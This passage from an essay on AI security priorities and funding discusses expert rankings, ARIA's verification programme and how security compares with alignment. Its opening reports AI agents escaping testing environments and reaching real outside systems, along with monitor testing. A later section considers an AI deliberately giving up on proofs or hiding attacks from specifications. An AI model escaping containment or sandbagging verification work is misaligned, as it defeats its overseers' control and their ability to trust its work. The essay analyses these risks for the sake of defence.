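These cases show that agents can get past real boundaries, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens, because a list of incidents doesn't include the total number of runs. Ten incidents would be alarming in a thousand runs, but in a billion they might mean that the defences work well.

*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report from 北京商报, is one of the few sources that give the total number of runs as well as the number of incidents. In July and August, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude had reached real outside systems, or about one per 47,000 runs. At the same rate, ten million runs would produce about 210 incidents.

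Even this figure is hard to interpret. The three incidents happened because an outside testing partner had misconfigured its network isolation, which gave the models internet access. If isolation worked in nearly all the other runs, those runs provide no evidence of what Claude does when it can get out. If only 300 of the 141,000 runs had a faulty network, for example, the rate among those runs would be 1%, and the overall rate would mostly measure how rarely the partner made mistakes.

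Testing new monitors by replaying past misbehaviour has a related weakness, because the test can include only misbehaviour that somebody noticed the first time. OpenAI ran such a test on a small set of situations in which a model had previously misbehaved. The new monitors caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and missed only actions that OpenAI judged to be of low severity.

The developer also chooses what to publish. At OpenAI, employees can propose an incident for public disclosure, and disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, this group is made up of the company's own leaders. They may act in good faith, but they have an obvious interest in what is disclosed.

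The public also cannot count on victims to fill the gaps. Two of the companies affected by Anthropic's incidents noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Outsiders do provide some information. The research group Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this by late September. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state says were at least 80 escapes from testing environments. A court could require the company to hand over records it would not otherwise have published, including records of how many runs there were.

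## How experts rank security work

Incident reports show developers and funders where defences failed but not what to build next, so several groups have asked experts to compare possible projects. Gekker and colleagues produced the most detailed ranking of security work, and their appendices include enough numbers to check how they arrived at it.

### From votes to a score

The researchers collected about 60 project ideas from five interviews. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then attended a workshop and suggested more. After the researchers removed duplicates, the participants rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5, but could skip any of them. Seven other experts scored how much work each project would take, and two researchers counted the serious existing efforts. The final list had 68 projects.

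Gekker and colleagues converted the importance votes to match the wording of their scoring guide:

| Vote | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | −10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

A single 5 therefore counts as much as ten 4s. They then calculated

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

The 1 stands for the new project. If three groups already work on something, the formula gives a fourth group a quarter of the credit.

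A resource hub, a public collection of security tools, guides and training materials, ranked highest on cost-effectiveness. Its average importance was 8.75 points, and only one set of votes fits the published average and spread. Twelve people voted, giving one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and one 1. Their votes total 100 + 10 + 5 + 0 − 10 = 105 points, and 105 ÷ 12 = 8.75. The published cost-effectiveness is 2.29, so the denominator, which combines effort and existing efforts, must be 8.75 ÷ 2.29, or about 3.8. The appendices don't list those two scores separately. The effort score would be 3.8 if nobody else was building a hub, and 1.9 if one group was.

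The votes for formal verification must have been three 5s, five 4s and two 3s, which average 35.2 points. Its cost-effectiveness is only 0.03, so the 35.2 points were divided by about 1,200, or between 1,000 and 1,400 allowing for rounding.

### Why verification is on only one of the lists

Gekker and colleagues published one top ten for importance and another for cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first for importance, followed by better sharing of information about threats and incidents. Secure code generation (using AI to write more secure code) was fifth and formal verification ninth. Neither made the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which starts with the hub, specifications for red-teaming and playbooks for responding to incidents.

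The last column of this table is worked out from the other two, as in the example of the hub:

| Area | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Effort × (existing efforts + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource hub | 8.75 | 2.29 | 3.8 |
| Audits of AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 | 21 |
| Red-teaming specifications | 18.00 | 1.27 | 14 |
| Incident playbooks | 11.50 | 1.00 | 12 |
| Deterrence strategy | 46.89 | 0.18 | 260 |
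| Secure code generation | 41.00 | 0.12 | 340 |
| Formal verification | 35.20 | 0.03 | about 1,200 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 | about 2,100 |

(Audits scored second for cost-effectiveness but are missing from the published list of ten, which has the eleventh-placed area instead. They do appear on the importance list.)

Formal verification has four times as many importance points as the hub, but the denominator of its score is about 300 times as large. Most of that difference must come from the effort score, since Gekker and colleagues say that existing efforts had the least influence of the three factors. The unusual points system helped formal verification by widening its lead in importance, which was only 4.1 to 2.75 on the original scale of 1 to 5.

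Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, a summary by the company that co-wrote the study, likewise says that many of the most important areas are among the hardest to carry out.

The effort scores may already be out of date, because the experts gave them before Anthropic's October study of AI-written proofs. Formal verification's effort would have to fall about 17-fold for it to reach tenth place, with a score of 0.51. Secure code generation would need about a fourfold fall. Succinct's experience of formalising proofs with Claude suggests a five- to tenfold reduction. This isn't quite enough for formal verification, and easier proofs would also attract more projects, which would lower its score again.

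That last effect is partly a flaw in the formula, which probably undervalues fields where projects complement each other. Splitting the credit makes sense for resource hubs, because a second hub would mostly duplicate the first. But verifying a hypervisor doesn't make it less useful to verify a compiler, and a system that needs both may gain little until both are done.

Cost-effectiveness also doesn't show how much money an area can use. A funder with a small budget could sensibly start with the hub, but one with a hundred times as much would soon have to consider the expensive items on the importance list, because it can't usefully build a hundred hubs.

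Neither list ranks the hardening of the world's existing software. The formal verification item that workshop participants scored covered research on provably preventing specific actions by an unaligned AI, such as copying its own weights to an outside server. An expert later wrote the chapter that proposes particular projects, including verified hypervisors and tamper-proof activity logs. Secure code generation comes closer to hardening existing software, since its chapter suggests using AI to translate old C code into Rust. The chapter also suggests contests in which one team writes a service while another attacks it.

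### How far to trust the rankings

With so few voters, one person's score can change the rankings a lot. If the only participant who gave the resource hub a 5 had given it a 4, its average would have fallen from 8.75 points to 1.25. That would have lowered its cost-effectiveness to 0.33 and moved it from first place to outside the top ten. If one of the five people who gave formal verification a 4 had given it a 5, it would have risen from ninth to fourth for importance, so the difference between fifth and ninth place means very little.

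The broad contrast between the lists is more reliable. Even with that extra 5, formal verification's cost-effectiveness would have been only about 0.04. But the contrast depends on effort scores from just seven people. They all had experience in AI and cybersecurity, which doesn't necessarily include writing proofs.

The sample wasn't random either, because the researchers recruited participants through professional networks and direct invitations. Only five of the 30 people they invited to an interview took part, and seven of about 20 people invited to score effort did so. People who already think AI security is urgent were probably more likely to accept.

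Some of the authors could also profit from the results. Two of the three who work for the red-teaming company Irregular co-founded it and own part of it. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. According to the disclosure statement, several recommendations, including the one on formal verification, could expand the market for Watertight's products.

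RAND, whose researchers co-wrote the study, had it reviewed by people with no financial interest in the recommendations. After they had read the full disclosure, RAND asked them whether the method could systematically favour the authors' companies. This is a real safeguard, but a reviewer can't easily tell how the votes would have gone if different people had been invited.

The high ranking of red-teaming specifications is the result that suits Irregular best. The invited experts provided the importance and effort scores behind it, but the researchers counted the existing efforts themselves. If they missed one, the true score would be at worst half of 1.27, which would still put the specifications sixth, so a small error in the count would not explain why they are on the list. However, the researchers also drew up the initial list of projects, which may have influenced what people thought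 of voting for.

### A survey across AI safety

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, and several outside collaborators published a broader survey a year earlier. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security, ranging from alignment and interpretability (the study of how models work internally) to data-centre security. Fifty-three researchers rated at least one area.

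For each area, respondents said on a scale of 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements:

- Solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning over 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- An extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues called the average answers importance and tractability, and multiplied them to get a "promise" score of up to 25. They ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each question. These are the top five and some of the security areas:

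| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and similar abilities | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
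| 5 | Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| 23 | Confidential computing and isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.67 |
| 31 | Security of weights and keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.63 |
| 44 | Access control and hardened interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |
| 54 | Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 |

Respondents thought access control was slightly more important than monitoring agents, but it ranked 40 places lower because they doubted that $10 million would achieve much. The ranking depends heavily on the wording of the question, since a test for hacking ability can be finished within two years on that budget, whereas new secure hardware probably can't. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend larger programmes for this kind of security work, lasting two to five years.

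Gekker and colleagues found the same pattern of important but difficult security work, although their formula gives difficulty far more weight. In the survey, low tractability can reduce an area's promise by a factor of five at most. In their formula, the denominator is hundreds of times larger for some areas than for others.

Formal verification's 54th place in the survey is weak evidence about whether to verify ordinary software. O'Brien and colleagues defined the area as proving properties of AI models and algorithms, which Dougherty, for one, has given up on. They also limited the list to work on a model or its immediate surroundings, so it had no entry for hardening hospitals or power grids. The survey closed in March 2025, when AI was still poor at writing proofs about software.

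Among the ranked areas, raters disagreed most about verifiable AI architectures, a category that includes guaranteed safe AI. The 12 people who rated it gave it an average of 3.92 for importance and 3.33 for tractability. Their disagreement may reflect the dispute over whether anyone can model the physical world well enough for a safety proof.

O'Brien and colleagues call their results "directional" because the sample was small. The top-ranked area had only three ratings for importance, all of them 5s.

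### A consensus without a ranking

It is easier to agree that a subject deserves research than to agree on its rank. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities that more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed at a conference in April 2025. It covers technical research on assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment, but it doesn't score or rank the topics.

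Verified design belongs to the development category. Song and colleagues list three approaches to it: turning what a model has learned into verified code, building world models with formal guarantees, and assembling systems from smaller verified parts, starting with the hardware. They also suggest proving that AI-written code and the measures that contain an AI meet precise specifications. But they write that current methods can't give strong assurances about how the most advanced models behave.

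Verified design's place on this list is weak evidence that it should get more money than anything else, because the list also includes better training data, interpretability, monitoring and much more. The listing also isn't an independent endorsement of guaranteed safe AI, because Tegmark, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who had all co-written *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, sat on the eight-member committee that planned the document. Participants did have several chances to object, though, and the committee revised its draft after written and spoken comments.

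A newer edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), appeared in July. It adds a section that arranges research priorities by policy area and keeps a section on verification.

The three projects also share some people. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, for example, co-wrote the security study, contributed to the 2025 Singapore document and gave feedback on the survey. The projects' agreement that security matters is therefore not fully independent.

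### Nobody asked about security against alignment

None of these studies had experts compare security directly with alignment. Gekker and colleagues ranked only security projects, and Song and colleagues gave no scores. The survey covered both subjects, but respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise, so mostly different people rated each subject.

Comparisons between the categories are unreliable. The six areas under "cybersecurity for AI models" have an average promise of 12.8, and the five under "scalable oversight and alignment techniques" average 11.8. But only about four people rated each cybersecurity area. If one of them had given every rating a point lower, the cybersecurity average would have fallen to about 11, below the alignment average. People may also overrate the field they chose to work in, and may do so more in one field than in the other.

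In a fair comparison, the same people would judge whether a given sum would reduce severe harm more if spent on, for example, verified sandboxes or training methods that make an agent less likely to attack its sandbox. Few people know both subjects well, so respondents would first need to hear the best case for each from someone who does.

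## Where funders put the money, and how they weigh alignment and capability control

Funders have to divide their money between security and alignment without a fair comparison of the two. The £59m Safeguarded AI programme, run by the British research agency ARIA, is the best-documented case because ARIA has explained its choices in detail, including why it abandoned some of them.

### How ARIA's plan changed

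The programme began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. In Dalrymple's original plan, mathematicians would develop languages for world models and specifications, a machine-learning team would train AI to use them, and other teams would try out the resulting gatekeeper in real industries. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that developers should release powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams received grants for early work on applications. For the machine-learning part, ARIA (2025) planned to pay up to five teams a total of £1m to write full proposals, then award a single £18m grant to a non-profit organisation. Applicants had to show that they could govern the new AI responsibly and keep it secure.

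ARIA cancelled the £18m grant in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought AI companies would soon produce many of the skills the grant was meant to pay for. He had already told colleagues that no applicant was likely to win, and the agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately.

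This was a good reason to stop, because a grant is worth only the difference it makes. If companies would have had equally good AI a year later, the £18m would have produced it only one year sooner. But ARIA gave up the chance to have a non-profit develop the AI under strict governance, and commercial models are not a substitute for that.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applied projects in the physical world, but let existing projects finish. It explains that AI progress had falsified its hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The gatekeeper plan depended on that hypothesis, because if anyone can download a dangerous model, a safe way to use AI protects only the people who choose it.

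In its May 2026 thesis, ARIA adds that an international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims at resilience, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann took over from Dalrymple, who stayed on as an adviser. ARIA's new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, led DARPA's HACMS programme, so she knows the best evidence for verified security first-hand, though she may also be inclined to favour it.

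The £18m went to tools. One is a kind of database that would accept a theorem only if it came with a valid proof, much as an ordinary database can reject a bank account without an owner. Many AI agents could add to it at once without forcing it to recheck everything. Other tools would help people review specifications, because ARIA expects that once AI writes the proofs, most of what people must trust will be in the specifications.

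ARIA compares its highest ambition to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most of today's databases. The comparison also shows the risk, since new foundational work is of little use unless many other people build on it.

### A £20m test of AI-written proofs

About a third of the programme's money is for a call that opened in May 2026. ARIA hypothesises that AI can make proofs cheap and fast enough to protect important software on a large scale. Ammann acknowledges in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that formal methods have so far remained a tool for specialists. She thinks AI could change this, and cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications. Given only the specification, ordinary AI models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in a language for verifying Rust, and 27% in Lean.

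ARIA planned to fund three to six building teams with about £2.5m to £3.5m each, and one independent red team with £2m to £3m. They work in eight-week cycles:

1. For six weeks, each building team writes and verifies a component.
2. For one week, the red team tries to break it.
3. In the last week, the building team studies the results and chooses its next target.

One of ARIA's suggested targets involves WireGuard, a program that creates private networks over the internet. Suppose an electricity company uses it to connect engineers' laptops to a power station. A separate program, the control plane, decides which laptops may reach which machines. An attacker who steals one laptop might try to reach other machines, or keep using the laptop after the company cancels its access.

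The specification would require that only authorised devices can learn about the power station's machines or reach them. The proof would have to show that this stays true whenever the company adds a laptop, changes a key or withdraws permission. It would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that the company has identified its engineers correctly, so someone who talked the help desk into registering a new laptop could still get in.

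ARIA expects each team to have two to four people and to use up to £200,000 of computing per cycle. The schedule leaves room for about seven cycles, so computing could cost £1.4m, nearly half of a £3m grant. Four people working for 15 months would put in five person-years, a quarter of what the original seL4 proof took. ARIA is in effect counting on AI to remove the effort that kept formal verification off the security experts' list of cost-effective measures.

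The hypothesis gains support if teams verify steadily larger components and the red team rarely breaks in. ARIA's testers have one week for each attack, compared with six for DARPA's red team, but they can watch the building teams' work and prepare. With five building teams and seven cycles, they would carry out 35 tests at roughly £57,000 to £86,000 each.

The test has no comparison group. If a verified component survives, the reason may be the proof or the engineers' skill. ARIA could learn more by having the red team also spend a week attacking an ordinary program that does the same job. For example, it could compare a verified SSH server, another of its suggestions, with OpenSSH. The call also lists what ARIA will judge, such as the realism of the threat model, but doesn't define what result would count as failure.

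Few people adopted the verified software miTLS, and ARIA has tried to avoid the same result. When choosing whom to fund, it considers how each team plans to reach real users. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs. If a team has taken no steps towards deployment within a year of finishing, ARIA may transfer the commercial rights or require the team to release the code.

The agency now funds eight cybersecurity projects, on subjects from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Eight building teams at the minimum of £2.5m each would use the whole £20m, leaving nothing for the red team. So either the red team is one of the eight, some grants are smaller than planned, or the budget has grown. The call remains open, with proposals reviewed quarterly. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* still lists £2.5m to £3.5m per team.

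### What other funders pay for

The British government announced much larger sums in October 2026. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) lists £70m for a centre that looks for vulnerabilities, £60m for a National Cyber Shield and £120m for the AI Security Institute. The other £165m is for biosecurity.

The government's reasons are partly commercial. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the package as a way both to expand British AI firms and to keep the country safe. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, quotes a minister's worry about relying "entirely on technology built overseas". Galbraith (2026), in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, warns that success depends on execution as well as technology. Project Glasswing's backlog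 supports this warning, because a centre that finds flaws faster than anyone patches them mostly adds to the number waiting to be fixed.

Britain also pays for proofs about seL4, a small operating system kernel. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains these proofs, thanks the National Cyber Security Centre for its support. The company finished proving seL4 correct on 64-bit ARM processors in 2024. In 2025, it proved that the kernel keeps programs from changing each other's data on those processors, and in August 2026, that it keeps them from learning each other's data without permission. The series took more than two years, even though people had already verified the kernel on other processors.

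AI companies mostly give services. *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) describes a program that combines Anthropic's models and engineers with outside security firms. Anthropic says that defenders are severely short of resources and that it has offered models and technical support to more than half of US states. Anthropic is starting with a small group of firms to learn what works.

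The OpenAI Foundation has made the largest promise. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, it will commit "up to billions" to resilience. The essay does not give a breakdown of the sum between proofs, patching and other kinds of protection.

*UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports the first grants from the institute's Alignment Project, which average £450,000. More than 800 teams applied and fewer than 8% were funded, so alignment research may be able to use more money, depending on how good the other proposals were.

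| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59m | Verification tools and applications, including £20m for cybersecurity |
| UK government | £130m | Vulnerability centre and Cyber Shield |
| UK government | £120m | AI Security Institute's testing, research and standards |
| AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | £27m | 60 alignment projects |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $5m | 11 projects on AI agents, cybersecurity, biosecurity and related subjects |
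| OpenAI Foundation | "Up to billions" | Resilience |

These amounts cover different periods, and the list is far from complete. It has no figures for the US government or for Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety research. It also leaves out what AI companies spend on aligning and securing their own models, which may well exceed most of the grants.

The categories also overlap. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes a grant to Apollo Research for monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. A monitor helps contain an agent without changing its goals, which makes this work closer to security, though many people would call it alignment research. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work by Vanessa Kosoy on the learning theory of AI safety in a programme that now concentrates on cybersecurity. In another programme, ARIA seeks provable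 security guarantees for agents that interact with one another.

A simple ratio of cyber defence funding to alignment funding can therefore mislead. The £130m for cyber defence is almost five times the £27m for alignment grants, but the ratio would fall to about one and a half if half of the AI Security Institute's £120m also went to alignment research.

### What filtering did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

None of these funders reports a separate budget for capability control, which AI developers mostly pay for themselves. The Chinese company Moonshot provided a rare measurement of its effect. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous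 model.

Filtering therefore removed 9.5 points of a 57.5-point improvement, or about a sixth. A likely explanation is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted the model to have.

A modest drop in test score can matter more in a long attack. If an attack has five steps, and a model's chance of completing each one equals its test score, the unfiltered model would succeed 0.905⁵, or about 61%, of the time, and the filtered one 0.81⁵, or about 35%. The previous model would succeed less than 1% of the time. But an attacker who can try three times with the filtered model has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. That attacker would need some extra time and computing power because of the filtering, and would perhaps face a greater risk of detection.

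Moonshot has also published the model's weights, so attackers can try to restore the missing skill with further training. Defenders who use the model to look for flaws may find it slightly less useful. Filtering seems like a way to delay attackers who want to use the model for hacking. It may work better for dangerous knowledge that has little to do with ordinary tasks, such as how to grow a particular pathogen.

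### The three approaches compared

| | Security engineering | Alignment | Capability control |
|---|---|---|---|
| People attacking with AI | Helps if they have to break into something | Helps little if they can retrain an open-weight model | Helps until they can get an equally capable model |
| A misaligned AI | Limits what it can reach | Aims to remove its reason to attack | Limits its skills or where anyone can use it |
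| Harm without hacking | Helps little | Helps if the AI would otherwise cause the harm itself | Can withhold some knowledge or access |
| If the other two fail | Still works against an AI that can't find a way through | Still works for models that are aligned | Still limits models whose weights nobody has stolen or retrained |
| Time until it helps | Days for a patch, months or years for a verified system | Some methods help now, but nobody knows when they will be reliable for much more capable AI | Immediate, but may not last |
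| Would industry pay anyway? | Often for its own systems, less often for shared software | For faults that customers notice | Sometimes, if the lost sales are small |

Of the three approaches, only security engineering can protect people from models whose developers did nothing to make them safe, and ARIA's change of plan reflects this. Gatekeepers and filters work only if whoever builds or runs the AI cooperates, while a water company can secure its own network whatever models Moonshot or any other developer releases.

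Alignment helps even when the people securing a network fail to anticipate some way an AI could cause harm, because an AI that doesn't want to cause harm won't look for it. An aligned AI could also be given broad access to email, money and laboratories, whereas strict permissions would make it much less useful. If an AI can outwit every security team, alignment may be the only one of the three that still works.

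What industry would fund anyway matters more to a charity or government than to a company. AI companies have a strong commercial reason to fix misbehaviour that customers see. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of the risk of unauthorised actions. But companies have less reason to study a fault that would appear only in a much more capable model, because nobody has complained about it yet. Outside money for alignment probably makes the most difference when it funds research on such faults.

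The same reasoning applies to verification. ARIA stopped its machine-learning project because companies were likely to do the work anyway, and in October 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Zellic all published large proofs about ordinary software. Funders now have less reason to pay for AI that is generally better at writing proofs, and more reason to pay for work these companies may neglect, such as helping the maintainers of a small library adopt a proof and keep it up to date.

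### Substitutes or complements

Security and alignment are partly substitutes and partly complements in the economic sense. Having more of one makes the other less valuable in some ways and more valuable in others.

Suppose a misaligned AI does serious damage to a power grid only if three things are true. It has to try, it has to be skilled enough, and the grid has to be open to attack. If m, c and v are the chances of each, given the ones before it, the risk is

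m × c × v.

With m = 20%, c = 50% and v = 50%, the risk is 5%. Security work that halves v would lower the risk by 2.5 percentage points. Alignment research and security work are substitutes in this respect, because if alignment research had already halved m, the same security work would lower the risk by only 1.25 points.

A funder may do better to split its money between alignment and security, because early work in a field often achieves more than later work. Suppose the first £50m spent on either approach halves its factor in the risk, and the next £50m reduces the remainder by a quarter. Spending £100m on security would lower the risk from 5% to about 1.9%, but spending £50m on each would lower it to 1.25%. Splitting the money also protects the funder against having misjudged one of the approaches. If the second £50m were as effective as the first, both plans would reduce the risk equally,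 and if early spending achieved little until a project was complete, concentrating the money could be better.

When a criminal uses an open-weight model, m is close to 100% no matter how well other developers align their AI. In that case, alignment research is a poor substitute for a secure grid, and capability control helps only if it applies to the criminal's model.

The formula leaves out how the approaches support one another. A company can't restrict access to a model for long if thieves can copy the weights. Researchers who study models that may be misaligned also need sandboxes the models can't escape.

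Verification also depends on alignment. ARIA writes that what it can gain from AI "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". A proof checker can reject a false proof, but it can't detect whether an AI deliberately gave up on a difficult proof, or noticed an attack and left it out of the specification. People can look for such omissions, but the trusted specifications and processor model for Signal already run to about 26,000 lines. ARIA is therefore watching whether alignment methods keep working as models improve, and whether it can assume that leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

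If later models are misaligned, AI will become less useful for building defences just when people need the defences most. But sound proofs that already exist will stay valid, which is a reason to verify important components soon, while the available models still seem to follow instructions.

### Better tools or a few verified programs

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes two kinds of bet funders could make. The long shot is to improve AI's verification skills enough for people to verify programs of more than a million lines. The other is to verify widely used programs of under 200,000 lines with tools that exist or will soon, and to plan for adoption from the start. Either way, the essay recommends paying for tools that fit programmers' normal work and for more benchmarks.

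Besides zlib, KVM and SQLite, the candidates for the safer bet are libcurl, the 149,000-line library behind curl, and Firecracker, a 50,000-line program that runs virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. A funder could also pay to verify only a system's design. This costs less, but programmers can still make mistakes when they turn the design into code.

The essay's advice depends on how much AI speeds up the work. Results from mathematics competitions suggested a speed-up of about 100 times, while one study of programmers found a 56% speed-up and another found a 19% slowdown. The essay estimates that, without a major effort, AI will speed up the work three- to tenfold over the next few years. Under its cost model, the work would still be too expensive for most large programs.

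Claude's October 2026 proofs about open-source libraries changed this choice. Part of the long shot has already succeeded, without a grant from a resilience funder. A shortage of people to write proofs is no longer a good reason to rule out verifying a program of 200,000 lines, though the proofs don't show that anyone can verify a browser.

Some of the tools still needed are difficult to build, and AI companies may have little reason to build them. Many banks and government offices still run programs in COBOL, which dates from 1959. A proof about COBOL code needs an exact description of what each instruction means, but suppliers sell different versions of the language. Researchers who attempted such a description in the 1990s said it covered only 40% of COBOL. Proofs about machine code could avoid some of this problem, but somebody would still have to work out what a decades-old payroll program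 was supposed to do. Tools are also lacking for programs that do several things at once, and the multi-core version of seL4 remains unverified.

ARIA is funding both the riskier and the safer approach. Its work on tools is the riskier one, while the £20m call is closer to the safer one and excludes projects that would produce only tools. This combination makes sense, because a team that tries to verify a real SSH server will soon discover which tools are missing. However, ARIA's tools may be out of date by the time they are finished, since the AI models they are designed for keep changing.

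For the safer bet, the October proofs shift the cost from writing proofs to the work around them. A proof that libcurl never crashes on certain inputs now looks feasible, but someone would have to decide what else it must never do, such as send a password to the wrong website. The maintainers, already overloaded with vulnerability reports, would have to check that these requirements match what their users need. A £3m grant could pay ten people £100,000 a year for three years to help them.

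They would also need help after the first proof is finished, because each new release needs an at least partly new proof. If a funder pays only for the first proof, it will cover a version that most people soon stop using.
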